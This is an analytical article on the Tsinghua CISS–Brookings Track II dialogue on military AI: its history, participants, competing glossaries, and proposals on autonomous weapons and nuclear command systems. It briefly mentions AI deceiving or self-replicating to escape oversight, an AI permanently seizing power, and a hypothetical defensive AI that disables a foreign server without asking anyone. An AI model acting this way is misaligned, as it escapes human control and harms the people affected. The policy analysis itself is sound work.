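# Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the US–China dialogue on AI

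## The centre and its unofficial dialogue with Brookings

The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing that works on foreign policy and security. Since October 2019 it has held unofficial talks on artificial intelligence and national security with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The participants are former officials, retired officers and academics from China and the United States. When the talks began, the two governments had no sustained dialogue on the subject. By June 2026 the teams had held 14 rounds. They began with AI-enabled weapon systems, in which AI performs some function, such as finding or selecting targets, with or without a human decision. More recently they have also spent a good deal of time on AI systems that escape human control, and on what terrorists or hackers might do with AI.

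### The centre and its founder

CISS's *External Security Risks for China 2026* (2026) gives 7 November 2018 as the centre's founding date. A week earlier, Tsinghua University had announced that Fu Ying, the centre's founder, was joining as an adjunct professor and honorary dean of its Institute of International Relations.

Fu was a career diplomat. According to her CISS biography, she joined the foreign ministry in 1978 and served as ambassador to the Philippines, Australia (2004–2007) and the United Kingdom (2007–2009), and as vice minister from 2009 to 2013. She then moved to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, where she chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee and was the congress's spokesperson. From 2018 to 2023 she was the committee's vice-chair. When the talks with Brookings opened, she had left the ministry but still held a post in the legislature, so "former official"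 is a slightly loose description of her. Her experience and position probably made her a more useful partner, because she knew Western capitals well and people in Beijing would read what she sent them.

In her founding message, which CISS keeps on its website, she wrote that China had caught up with other countries in the number of its think tanks but not in their quality. She gave the new centre two missions: to advise on foreign policymaking and to explain Chinese policy to foreigners. AI and national security was among the main research interests she named at the outset. She also wrote that think tanks should keep to "the political direction of serving the Party, the country and the people".

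CISS's current staff list has Da Wei, a professor of international relations, as director and Chen Qi, Liu Feng and Xiao Qian as his deputies. Xiao, who has taken part in the AI dialogue since its first round, also directs Tsinghua's Office of International Affairs and is a vice dean of its Institute for AI International Governance. A deputy secretary of the university's Communist Party committee heads the centre's management committee. Fu is not on the list, though she remains active. When she led the Chinese delegation to an Arctic conference in Iceland in October 2026, CISS described her as its director. The biography attached to her essay *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* gives her title as "Founding Chair", which fits the staff list better.

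CISS is a university centre, not a government office, but it says it "serves China's foreign policy and national security endeavors". This plausibly gives the Chinese participants less room to depart from official positions, but it also means that what they are willing to discuss gives the Americans some idea of what Beijing will tolerate.

### What Track II means

A Track II dialogue is a set of talks between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. Official talks, or Track 1, are between serving government representatives who speak for their states. Track 1.5 talks include both serving officials and outsiders. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes one such meeting in Beijing in August 2026, where Chinese government agencies and think tanks met an American side that included the Asia Society.

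John Allen, a retired four-star US Marine Corps general who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, was president of Brookings when the dialogue began. One question he listed for the two teams in the early rounds was whether there should be "AI-free zones", areas where countries would agree not to use AI-enabled weapons. Because the dialogue was unofficial, Allen could ask this without committing anyone. A serving American general would have needed clearance from Washington to put the same question to a Chinese counterpart, and it would have looked like an offer to restrict US forces.

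R. David Edelman, a former US official who has taken part in the talks, makes the same point from the government's side in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a United Nations conference. He says governments keep "total deniability" about what comes out of a Track II process and can adopt or reject its ideas. He adds that officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion on a single question.

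The separation from government is not complete, however. In April 2024, Xiao Qian and her colleague Zhu Rongsheng wrote in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. Both governments could therefore follow the discussions without taking responsibility for them.

### From Beijing to the fourteenth round

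Participants described the dialogue's origin at a public Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped set up the talks while at Brookings, recalled that by about 2018 the phrase "arms race" was common in both capitals. AI had recently beaten the best human players of the board game Go, and the two governments had little trust in each other and communicated very little about AI. He and his colleagues also had a theory, drawn from nuclear weapons, that useful norms emerge first between two powers and then spread to others. Xiao dated the practical beginning to July 2019, when Tsinghua's World Peace Forum held a special session on AI. Afterwards Brookings approached Fu Ying about a bilateral dialogue, and the first round followed in October.

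That round took place in Beijing, the second in Munich in February 2020, and the third online in October 2020 because of the pandemic (Fu and Allen, 2020, *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*). Each lasted a day. By February 2024 the teams had reached their ninth round, again in Munich. The twelfth was there on 13–14 February 2025 (CISS, 2025, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)*), the thirteenth in Dubai that November, and the fourteenth back in Munich on 11–12 February 2026. In June 2026, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) still gave the total as 14 in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The teams have since met in Geneva on 17 June, which CISS (2026) called an "intersessional" meeting, and in New York in late September, at a meeting that was not numbered as a round.

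Xiao and Zhu claim that the teams held two dialogues a year even when relations between the countries were at their worst. On average, the dates support this, with 14 rounds between October 2019 and February 2026, or about one every six months.

The agenda has shifted over that time. In 2020 the teams discussed which targets and training data should be off limits for AI-enabled weapons, and how much human oversight such weapons need. At the Dubai round, which CISS (2025) describes, they discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and ran exercises on non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently. Three months later in Munich, the subjects included biological security and ways to keep AI systems under control. The meetings have also grown. CISS counted more than 30 participants in Dubai, and CISS (2026) reports more than 40 in Munich.

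### Who takes part and who pays

Allen and Fu led the project at the start. By January 2025 Colin Kahl, who had been under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, had headed the American team for about two years. Edelman and Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China center and worked on US–China relations in government, also take part regularly. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution at Stanford has designed many of the crisis scenarios.

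Xiao Qian has provided continuity on the Chinese side. Sun Chenghao and Dong Ting are researchers at CISS; Dong joined through the working group on terminology in September 2023. Other participants come from outside CISS, including Qi Haotian of Peking University and Lu Chuanying, a cyberspace specialist who was at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies when he joined the 2025 webinar. In April 2024 CISS published a list of 17 members. Two were retired senior colonels who had worked at the National Defense University, and the list ended with a note about "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Outsiders therefore can't say exactly how close the Chinese team is to the government or the military.

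The dialogue's funding has come from two private bodies: the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, the philanthropy of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest. In 2020 Fu and Allen named both as co-organisers alongside CISS and Brookings. At the 2025 webinar Kahl thanked only Minderoo and said the dialogue would not be possible without its support. Forrest also spoke there and gave "no harm to citizens" as the slogan behind his funding. Minderoo has also convened its own meetings. In September 2025 it invited members of the CISS team to a roundtable on military AI in New York, where Brookings and several governments were also present (CISS, 2025). Minderoo publicly pursues a cause of its own, though none of this shows that it steers the teams' conclusions.

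### How the meetings work

The teams first agreed to keep both their discussions and their findings confidential, and did so until December 2020, when Fu and Allen published a pair of essays in *Noema*, the Berggruen Institute's magazine. Meserole thought the confidentiality had taken pressure off the talks. He also gave some credit to dinners and side conversations, and considered it lucky that the group had met twice in person before the pandemic moved its meetings online.

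Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos for the other. Meserole most valued those that described how AI systems fail. He reasoned that if each country believes the other doesn't understand these failures and is rushing ahead without safeguards, each has a motive to cut corners too. A memo from the other side describing the same failures weakens that motive. This seems right, but a memo reassures only the people who read it, and most of them were not responsible for buying weapons.

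The group next worked through scenarios. Schneider began with simple hypotheticals, such as the accidental use of an AI-enabled conventional weapon, and found that they let the group discuss AI and nuclear weapons sooner than she had expected. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. Later, when the teams met in person, Chinese and American participants played on the same side. The two teams took turns drafting the scenarios, and Schneider found their choices informative because they showed what each team feared most.

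The two teams mostly publish separately. The American experts alone wrote Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which links to lists that the Chinese experts wrote. By contrast, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025), which came out of equally private Track II talks between the two countries on the digital economy, is a single text that both delegations put their names to. Publishing separately means that neither team has to defend the other's wording at home, but readers who want to know what the teams agreed have to compare two accounts that may not match.

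### Two accounts from April 2024

In April 2024 the two sides published accounts of the dialogue that did not match very well. Hass and Kahl published Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* on 5 April, and the centre released its own summary, the *Interim Report* (2024), the next day. Both cover the same nine rounds and appeared shortly before the first official US–China talks on AI.

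| Subject | Brookings, 5 April | CISS, 6 April |
|---|---|---|
| International law | AI-enabled weapons should comply with it, especially the rules of distinction and proportionality | No mention |
| Human control of weapons | Agreement on "appropriate human oversight or control" | No mention |
| Nuclear weapons | Humans must keep control of the final decision to use them | No mention |
| Definitions | Six terms compared, with no attempt at a shared definition | The same six discussed; 25 terms with "joint interpretation" |
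| Crisis scenarios | No mention | Agreement to set up a working group |
| Dangers of AI | Attacks on infrastructure, pathogens and deepfakes, as subjects for the official talks | Unpredictability, bias and misuse by hackers or terrorists, as concerns the experts share |

(Distinction means telling military targets from civilian ones. Proportionality forbids attacks whose harm to civilians would be excessive next to the military gain.)

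Some of the gaps only reflect choices about what to include. Allen had already written in a 2020 article, published jointly with Fu, that both teams affirmed the points about international law and human oversight. CISS's omission of these points in 2024 is therefore not evidence that the Chinese experts had changed their minds.

The disagreement about definitions is more substantial. Xiao and Zhu, writing later the same month, went further than the interim report and wrote of "consensus on 25 terms", though they conceded that the teams still differed over how to tell autonomy from intelligence. Hass and Kahl wrote that the teams had deliberately not looked for common definitions and had instead compared those of their own governments. Perhaps "joint interpretation" meant only that both sides had explained how they used the same 25 terms. Dong Ting's later remarks at the 2025 webinar support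 this reading. She said that when the group discussed a term like "meaningful human control", it was mapping why the two sides understood it differently, not just trying to agree on a definition. The separate glossaries also support this reading, so the Brookings account seems more accurate on this question.

It is harder to establish whether the experts agreed on the nuclear point. Hass and Kahl reported that they had, seven months before Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in Lima in November 2024. Neither the CISS interim report nor the article by Xiao and Zhu contains the word "nuclear", so of these accounts from before the summit, only the American one records an agreement. I would not read the Chinese omission as a denial. Chinese scholars may have preferred not to announce a position on nuclear weapons before their own leader had taken one. The subject did appear in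 CISS's reports after Lima. According to its account of the Dubai round, the teams discussed AI and nuclear weapons on the basis of the consensus the two presidents had reached.

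## How the two sides define the same terms

The two teams published the first of their separate lists of definitions on 30 August 2024. The lists have nearly the same headings, so readers can compare them entry by entry. According to Brookings (2024), the purpose is "a precise understanding of each other's intended meanings". Hass and Kahl, writing for Brookings, called a shared definition the "lowest common denominator", presumably because it would be too vague to show the differences the teams wanted to find.

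Xiao Qian seems to have hoped for more. At the 2025 webinar hosted by Brookings, she pointed to the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council published in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussions. She asked why China and the United States could not do the same. Forrest also spoke at the webinar of a "common glossary", as if one existed.

In February 2025 they moved on to terms about risk. They proposed 20, and each side then defined nine of them, according to CISS. The Americans added nine entries to their list that March, and a tenth, "loss of control", on 20 January 2026. The Chinese paper on the same term, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), by the military law scholar Li Qiang, appeared the same day.

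Neither side's list is official. The Americans took many definitions from Pentagon documents but offer none of them as "official or authoritative". The Chinese list, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), comes from a university working group. The Chinese original, *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), names 14 members, two of whom work at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military.

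| Term | American team | Chinese team |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" | No single definition; divides these weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" |
| Meaningful human control | Operators make "informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons" | People confirm what the weapon does at "critical mission points" |
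| Loss of control | "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system" | The system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

### Autonomous weapons

The American definition, from the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, only describes a type of weapon. The directive does not forbid such weapons, but requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

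The Chinese entry is closer to a policy than a definition. It reproduces passages from China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which Chinese diplomats submitted to UN talks in Geneva. They proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones, and they warned that a general ban could damage countries' legitimate defences. The entry doesn't specify what makes a weapon autonomous. Tsinghua CISS comes closest in a separate entry, which defines autonomous control as a system deciding and acting "without human intervention". The American entry on autonomy also includes systems that work "with minimal supervision", so a lightly supervised machine could be autonomous under the American definition but not the Chinese one.

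Under the American definition, a drone that circles over an area, picks out armoured vehicles by itself and attacks them is an autonomous weapon, even if its operator watches on a screen and can call it off at any time. The definition expressly includes "operator-supervised" systems, which a person can override.

The Chinese working paper gives five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

| Characteristic | Wording in the working paper | Does the drone have it? |
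|---|---|---|
| Lethality | "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means" | Yes |
| Autonomy | "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task" | Doubtful: the operator may never intervene, but could |
| Impossibility for termination | "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation" | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | "killing and maiming regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" | No, if it attacks only armoured vehicles |
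| Evolution | Through contact with its environment it "can learn autonomously" and expand its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations" | No, unless it goes on learning in the field |

China proposed a ban on weapons with all five listed characteristics. The drone therefore falls outside the ban because its operator can call it off, whatever the answers in the other rows. The paper also describes the list as "not limited to" these five, and if a weapon had to meet every item, adding more would narrow the ban further.

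In the working paper, an acceptable weapon must always be under human control, allow people to suspend it at any time, and comply with the basic principles of the laws of war. A drone can meet these conditions while its radio link works. If the enemy jams the link, the operator can no longer call the drone off, so it no longer qualifies as acceptable. It does not meet the definition of unacceptable either, because it still tells one target from another and does not learn. The working paper has no category for such a weapon, even though jamming is a normal part of modern war.

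If both governments signed a ban on "autonomous weapons" and each applied its own side's definition, the United States would have to give up the drone, and probably also the supervised ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles. China could keep an identical drone, because under its definition the ban would cover only weapons with all five characteristics. The United States would then accuse China of cheating, and China could deny it in good faith.

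China also seems to be giving up little, since few armed forces would want a weapon that kills regardless of target and that nobody can stop. A ban can be narrow without requiring five conditions at once, though a defender of the Chinese test could argue that weapons without any human oversight may arrive soon and that states are more likely to agree on a narrow ban than a wide one. In 2022, seven European countries also proposed outlawing one class of weapons and regulating another, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the Geneva talks. They would have outlawed lethal systems "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". Unlike the Chinese ban, theirs would cover a weapon that nobody controls but that attacks only tanks and never learns.

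### Meaningful human control

The Chinese team set a stricter standard for "meaningful human control" than the Americans did. Tsinghua CISS notes that the term is a scholars' concept and not an official military term. The American definition also comes from scholars, in a primer by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. The phrase in the Chinese original, 有目的的人类控制, is closer to "purposeful human control".

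The Chinese team's definition requires a person to confirm the weapon's conclusions at points such as verifying the target and just before the strike. The drone does not meet this requirement because it attacks unless someone stops it. It could meet the American definition, which requires operators to make an informed decision to use the weapon, know enough about the target and the setting to judge that the attack is lawful, and have proper training on a tested system. An officer who sends the drone into an area that holds only enemy armour might meet all these conditions at launch.

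So the same drone can be "acceptable", and therefore "always under human control", according to the passages that the Chinese team took from its government, but lack meaningful human control according to the entry that the team wrote itself. The working group did not explain how to reconcile the two. Under these definitions, a rule requiring "meaningful human control" would restrict China more than the United States, while a ban on autonomous weapons would restrict the United States more. However, Beijing would be free to ignore the CISS reading of "meaningful human control".

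### Loss of control

Both teams' definitions of loss of control include cases where people can no longer oversee an AI system. The Americans add possible causes, including deception and self-replication. The Chinese definition also includes, after an "or", cases where a system does not pursue the objectives people intended. If a drone mistook a bus for a tank and the operator stopped it in time, that could be a loss of control in the Chinese sense but not in the American one. Under an agreement to notify the other side of every "loss of control", Beijing would then report far more incidents than Washington, or would suspect Washington of hiding some.

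The Chinese paper also lists cases in which terrorists use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In these cases, dangerous knowledge has spread, but the AI system may be doing exactly what its user asks. Most English-speaking specialists would call this misuse, which the American team's definition does not mention.

Tsinghua CISS states that Chinese literature has no established definition of loss of control for AI, so Li started from "control" and treated anything short of it as loss. The definition is therefore only as clear as the idea of control behind it, and a system nobody ever controlled counts as one that people have lost control of. Li's closing diagram shows control as a matter of degree, with risk rising as control falls, but he does not say how far control must fall before it is lost.

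Li suggests adapting two tests that lawyers use to decide when a state controls an armed group, with "the AI system" in place of the group. A state has "overall control" if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions as well as paying, training or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular act. The drone's operator planned the mission, which points to overall control, but never ordered an attack on a particular vehicle, so under the effective control test the operator did not control the drone even when it worked perfectly. A more basic problem with the analogy is that the legal tests help settle who is responsible for an act after it has happened, whereas an operator needs to know whether the machine will stop when told to.

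### Strategic stability and existential risk

The American team calls strategic stability an "impermanent condition" in which "neither actor has a rational incentive to initiate the use of military force". This definition covers any use of force, nuclear or not, and concerns only the motive to attack.

Some Chinese scholars use "strategic stability" more broadly than Americans do. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, an article on how American military AI affects stability between the two countries, divide it into crisis stability and arms-race stability. Crisis stability is close to the American idea, and they worry that AI could undermine it by encouraging a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Arms-race stability concerns what each side builds, and they argue that American military AI may set off a race and make arsenals harder to assess. Ding and Jiang work at universities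 in Shanghai and were not writing for the CISS glossary, so their usage is only a guide to how Chinese experts may understand the phrase. If the Chinese government shares their usage, it would understand a promise to "preserve strategic stability" as a limit on new American systems. Under the American definition, the United States could make the same promise and keep building new systems, as long as they gave nobody a reason to strike first.

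The American team defined an existential risk as an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population, or make at least half of global infrastructure or livable environment unusable, "immediately, but not necessarily permanently". This is far from the usual meaning. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) describes a catastrophe that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential", such as human extinction.

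Numerical thresholds have some appeal for military planners because they might avoid arguments about what humanity's potential is, but these thresholds give strange results. Read literally, the definition would classify a power failure that disabled half the world's infrastructure for a day as existential. It would exclude an AI system that permanently seized power but left most people unharmed and the electricity on, although many researchers would treat that as a central case. The team defines "catastrophic" risk with the same percentages for a single nation, so a disaster that permanently harmed 250 million people in China would fall short of the population threshold.

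The Chinese paper on loss of control does not define existential risk, but it quotes a passage from China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 about risks that could threaten "the survival and development of humanity". That passage is closer to the Future of Life Institute's meaning than the American glossary is. Chinese participants may still be wary of the English term. In a September 2025 essay on the CISS website, Dong Ting argued that American talk of "existential risks" from the most advanced models draws attention to Silicon Valley's systems and makes its companies both the source of danger and essential partners in controlling it. She sees deciding which AI risks come first as partly a contest between states.

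Hass had noticed a related gap at the 2025 webinar, where the Chinese participants seemed more doubtful that artificial general intelligence, AI that equals or surpasses human thinking, would arrive soon or at all. Dong traced this to a Chinese view of intelligence as endless learning from experience and to Chinese companies' focus on practical applications, though the second explanation is easier to check.

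### Whether definitions matter

Definitions are easy to write, and these are not binding. Neither government has adopted the lists, and the American experts write that official policy will supersede theirs. A state can build a weapon whatever the glossary calls it. A sceptic could add that comparing the Pentagon directive with China's working paper already showed the most important contrast, which is over autonomous weapons.

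Governments already use the same words about human control of weapons, but those words can cover very different levels of machine autonomy. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, told the South China Morning Post that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the current climate, but that countries broadly agreed on keeping human control over the use of force. Two governments could sign a statement to that effect and still field quite different weapons, because one could take it to mean that a person approves every strike and the other that a person can call the weapon off.

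The lists restrain nobody, as the sceptic says, but they are still useful where there was no official text to consult. The Chinese team says this was true of "meaningful human control" and largely true of "loss of control". The Americans learned how a group of well-connected scholars understands those two terms, though Beijing might read them differently in a treaty.

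## Limits proposed for military AI

Since 2019, members of both teams have proposed bans on certain uses of military AI, rules about human approval, and ways to warn each other of accidents. None of these proposals binds either government. The early ones dealt with weapons in general, but most of the recent ones concern nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which a state watches for nuclear attack and orders or withholds its own.

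### The 2020 essays

When Fu and Allen first discussed the dialogue publicly in December 2020, Allen listed four topics that the teams had worked on: off-limits targets, off-limits data, proportionality and human oversight, and the part the two countries should play in writing international norms.

The question about data included a proposal that states agree not to corrupt each other's training data to make weapons mistake civilian targets for military ones, or military targets for civilian ones. The second promise is harder, because an army has little reason to make its own civilians look like military targets but would gain a lot if enemy weapons mistook its tanks for buses, which is close to ordinary camouflage.

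Both teams affirmed the points about international law and "appropriate human oversight or control" that CISS later left out of its interim report. They also affirmed that the talks should continue. Allen added that complying with the law would mean training developers as well as operators and holding both responsible. These commitments are modest, since the law already applies to any weapon and each military can decide how much oversight is "appropriate."

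Fu also wanted countries to "prohibit assisted decision-making systems that are not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Elsewhere in her essay she wrote that no current approach to AI accurately reflects human responsibility, so her proposal, taken literally, would ban every AI system that advises commanders, though she probably meant something narrower. Allen did not list the proposal among the points of agreement.

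Fu argued against relying on a total ban on weapons that find and kill people by themselves, because a global consensus would be hard to reach and armed forces would adopt AI while negotiations dragged on. She preferred to hold such weapons to existing law. Her predictions about the politics have been right so far. However, she doubted that AI could reliably tell soldiers from civilians or limit collateral damage. Existing law forbids attacks that cannot make that distinction, so strict enforcement would amount to a ban on some of these weapons in populated areas. A government that resists a ban would presumably resist that reading of the law too.

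The Chinese side proposed sorting weapons into five grades: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. Fu hoped this would clarify the human role at each grade. She did not define the boundaries between grades or say which grades states should restrict. A weapon's grade could also change in use, since jamming could turn a supervised drone into a fully automated one.

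Allen argued for acting quickly on the grounds that states give up weapons more readily before they have paid for them and built plans around them. That opportunity has shrunk. In September 2026, China's minister of state security wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Reuters).

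### Chinese proposals on nuclear systems

Zhu Rongsheng's December 2021 report for Tsinghua CISS drew on the first five rounds of the dialogue. He wrote that veteran soldiers and diplomats in the talks had worried about a war that neither country intended. One of his own worries was speed. He cited a war game by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which both countries deployed many unmanned systems in East Asia. With little communication and a fast-moving battlefield, the two countries lost control of a crisis and ended up in a local war.

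Zhu urged the great powers to settle the limits of military competition soon. He noted that scholars generally proposed ruling out AI in nuclear weapons, as well as machines that evolve by themselves and attack people autonomously. He also complained that American officials promised to keep launch decisions in human hands while the US Air Force put AI on aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs, such as the B-2. The criticism is fair because a person can order a strike and still depend on software to find the target. But three of the four causes he gave for tension over military AI were American actions or misperceptions, and he discussed no Chinese weapon.

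By 2026, Sun Chenghao of CISS had given up on a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. In the June collection by Xiao and colleagues, he called such a ban "unrealistic" and wrote that both sides should also consider AI's benefits. Jiang (2025), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, describes some of these: faster reactions, a better picture of events and more resilient systems. By contrast, Robin Geiss of the UN's disarmament research institute told the South China Morning Post that countries broadly agreed on keeping AI strictly out of nuclear command and control. Sun's view seems closer to what the two militaries are doing. Baptista and Chen cite Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

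Sun proposes instead to break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, identify the risks at each step, and agree on red lines, meaning uses of AI that both sides would rule out. For example, AI might sort satellite data and flag a possible missile launch, an officer would check the warning, and a president would decide whether to fire. The principle that Biden and Xi endorsed in 2024 covers only the president's decision. A false alarm from the AI could still mislead a president who has a few minutes to decide.

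Qi Haotian of Peking University similarly argues in the same collection that controlling "the button" is not enough, because AI enters at many places in a chain of people and machines. He is more worried about nuclear deterrence than about individual battlefield weapons. If AI helps the stronger side find its rival's nuclear forces, the weaker side may feel that it must use them before they are destroyed. He suggests a mutual pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. China already has such a policy and the United States does not, so the pledge would mainly change American policy. It would not fully remove the fear, because a state could destroy some of its rival's nuclear forces with conventional missiles without breaking the pledge.

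### Sisson's model of a crisis

In late 2025, Brookings published an exchange about which of these dangers to tackle first. Melanie Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divided an "AI-powered military crisis" into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis can start with a technical failure or when a government decides to use AI in a way that is provocative or dangerous, whether or not it realises this.

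Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who has taken part in the dialogue, later gave an example that fits this model. A country's defensive AI reacts to suspicious activity on a network, and the other side takes the reaction for an attack. With some invented details, the four phases could look like this:

- **Initiation:** An American defensive AI mistakes routine traffic from a Chinese server for an intrusion.
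- **Action:** Within seconds, and without asking anyone, it disables the server.
- **Effect:** The server also carried military communications, and a Chinese command post loses contact with some of its units.
- **Response:** Chinese commanders think an attack has begun and retaliate against American networks. If American systems answer automatically, a second round begins.

This is an accident because of how the action was initiated, but that happened inside American software, where the Chinese commanders cannot see it. They see only the action and its effect.

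Sisson distinguishes governance, which makes a crisis less likely, from preparedness, which limits the harm if one occurs. For example, a rule that a person must approve any action outside the AI's own network would be governance, while a procedure for Washington to explain an error before Beijing retaliates would be preparedness.

Since governments cannot address every danger at once, she offers three ways to rank them. The most familiar is to multiply the probability of an event by the seriousness of its effects, but she concedes that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. A rough estimate can still be enough when one event would be far deadlier than another. For example, if a drone error kills 50 people once every ten years, it causes an average of five deaths a year. A nuclear accident that would kill 100 million people is the greater danger on this measure unless its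 annual probability is below one in 20 million. Governments would need much better estimates to compare, say, a collision at sea with a cyberattack on a port.

A second method is to count the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system could cause a crisis. Sisson notes that some scenarios are unforeseeable. The count also depends on how finely analysts divide the scenarios, since they can turn one cyberattack scenario into ten by listing ten targets. The third method ranks systems by technical maturity, so that governments deal first with those closest to deployment. This ranking needs regular updates as the technology changes. Sisson sees no reason to trust any of the three methods more than the others, but doesn't think this excuses doing nothing.

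### Replies from Kahl, Sun and Xiao

Colin Kahl, the head of the American team, doubted that the two countries could verify much even if they agreed on priorities. In his reply to Sisson, he described a "double-distinguishability problem". The same AI software can sit in civilian and military networks, and a drone that uses AI can look identical to one that does not. Inspectors would have to look inside the systems, which could expose weaknesses or help spies.

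He therefore proposed measures that would be worth having without a verifiable treaty. They include a shared classification of AI failures and standard procedures for communicating after an accident. Five others show how much his own objection limits what each side could check:

| Kahl's measure | Could the other side tell whether it was kept? |
|---|---|
| Notify each other of exercises with AI-enabled systems | Partly: it can watch a large exercise but may not know which systems use AI |
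| Exchange principles and documents on testing | It can read them but cannot confirm that anyone follows them |
| Require human approval for any use of weapons in routine encounters, such as air intercepts | No: it would see the shot but not who approved it |
| Never fake official messages with AI, and agree on ways to authenticate them | Largely: it can test authentication with every message |
| Never use AI to interfere with the other's NC3 | Only if it detects the interference, traces it and shows that AI was involved |

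Kahl took hope from the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear arsenals despite intense rivalry. His own argument weakens this comparison, because rivals cannot count each other's software the way they could count missile silos.

Sun accepted that nobody can calculate the probabilities, for lack of data on real military AI failures. He favoured starting with mature systems while monitoring newer ones, in case an immature technology suddenly becomes usable. He also warned that human control is often nominal, because the person merely approves what the machine recommends and has little opportunity to intervene. His proposal would require a person to approve or supervise the machine's actions in nuclear command and in identifying targets for lethal attacks. Some surveillance and logistics systems could eventually run without constant control.

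This division has two weaknesses. Supervision can mean that the machine acts unless someone stops it, which is a loose standard for nuclear command. Surveillance, which Sun would supervise less, can produce a false warning that leads a president to launch nuclear weapons.

Xiao Qian, who was more interested in politics, described a security dilemma in her contribution to *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao 2025), in which each state makes itself safer in ways that frighten the other. She considered rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward", through small steps such as exchanges on AI safety principles. But confidence-building measures are meant for rivals that don't trust each other, so the two governments could adopt several of the measures Kahl proposed before trust is rebuilt. Qi thinks "security dilemma" is too mild a description, because both countries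 want to use AI to gain an advantage and not just to protect what they have.

The Chinese experts Xiao and Sun both called for "red lines", but they meant different things. Xiao meant sensitive areas where the two countries cannot cooperate, and she asked both countries not to keep expanding them. Sun, in his reply, meant military uses of AI that states should forbid.

Sisson conceded that her model left out technical detail and politics. She wanted discussion to avoid both technical arguments that decision-makers cannot follow and abstractions that give them nothing to decide. She offered the model as an aid to thinking "when the time is right".

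### The September 2026 proposals

In September 2026, shortly before Xi visited Washington, Sisson and Jiang made more specific proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to Baptista and Chen, Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, along with protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wanted a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", which the separate glossaries do not provide. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

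On cyberattacks, these limits are weaker than Kahl's. He would have the two countries promise never to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. Sisson's rule would still allow such an attack if a person made the decision. A weaker rule may be easier for militaries to accept, but the country under attack could not know whether a person had approved the attack. The rule also does not cover cases where a person authorises an operation against an ordinary military network and the AI then spreads into a nuclear one. It might not even cover the defensive AI in Jiang's example, because its owner would say that it was defending a network and had not initiated an attack.

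Both sides would also have to agree on what belongs to NC3. Sun had pointed out that the same missiles, bombers and satellite channels often serve nuclear and conventional missions. Jiang similarly notes that NC3 networks may include many civilian and dual-use parts, and asks the two countries to explore how to tell the different parts apart. Each side could tell the other which parts are nuclear, but that would also give the other side a list of targets.

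Another proposal in Jiang's policy brief avoids some of these difficulties. It would ban unmanned platforms from carrying nuclear weapons, beginning with a promise not to deploy them in places such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. An unmanned aircraft or submarine is a physical object that the other side may be able to observe, although it would be harder to establish what it carries.

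### Whether anyone would answer the hotline

Jiang's hotline would let one government tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation before the other treated it as an attack. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes such channels as confidence-building measures, which help rivals understand each other but have no enforcement or verification. These measures are voluntary, so a hotline can help only if both sides choose to use it.

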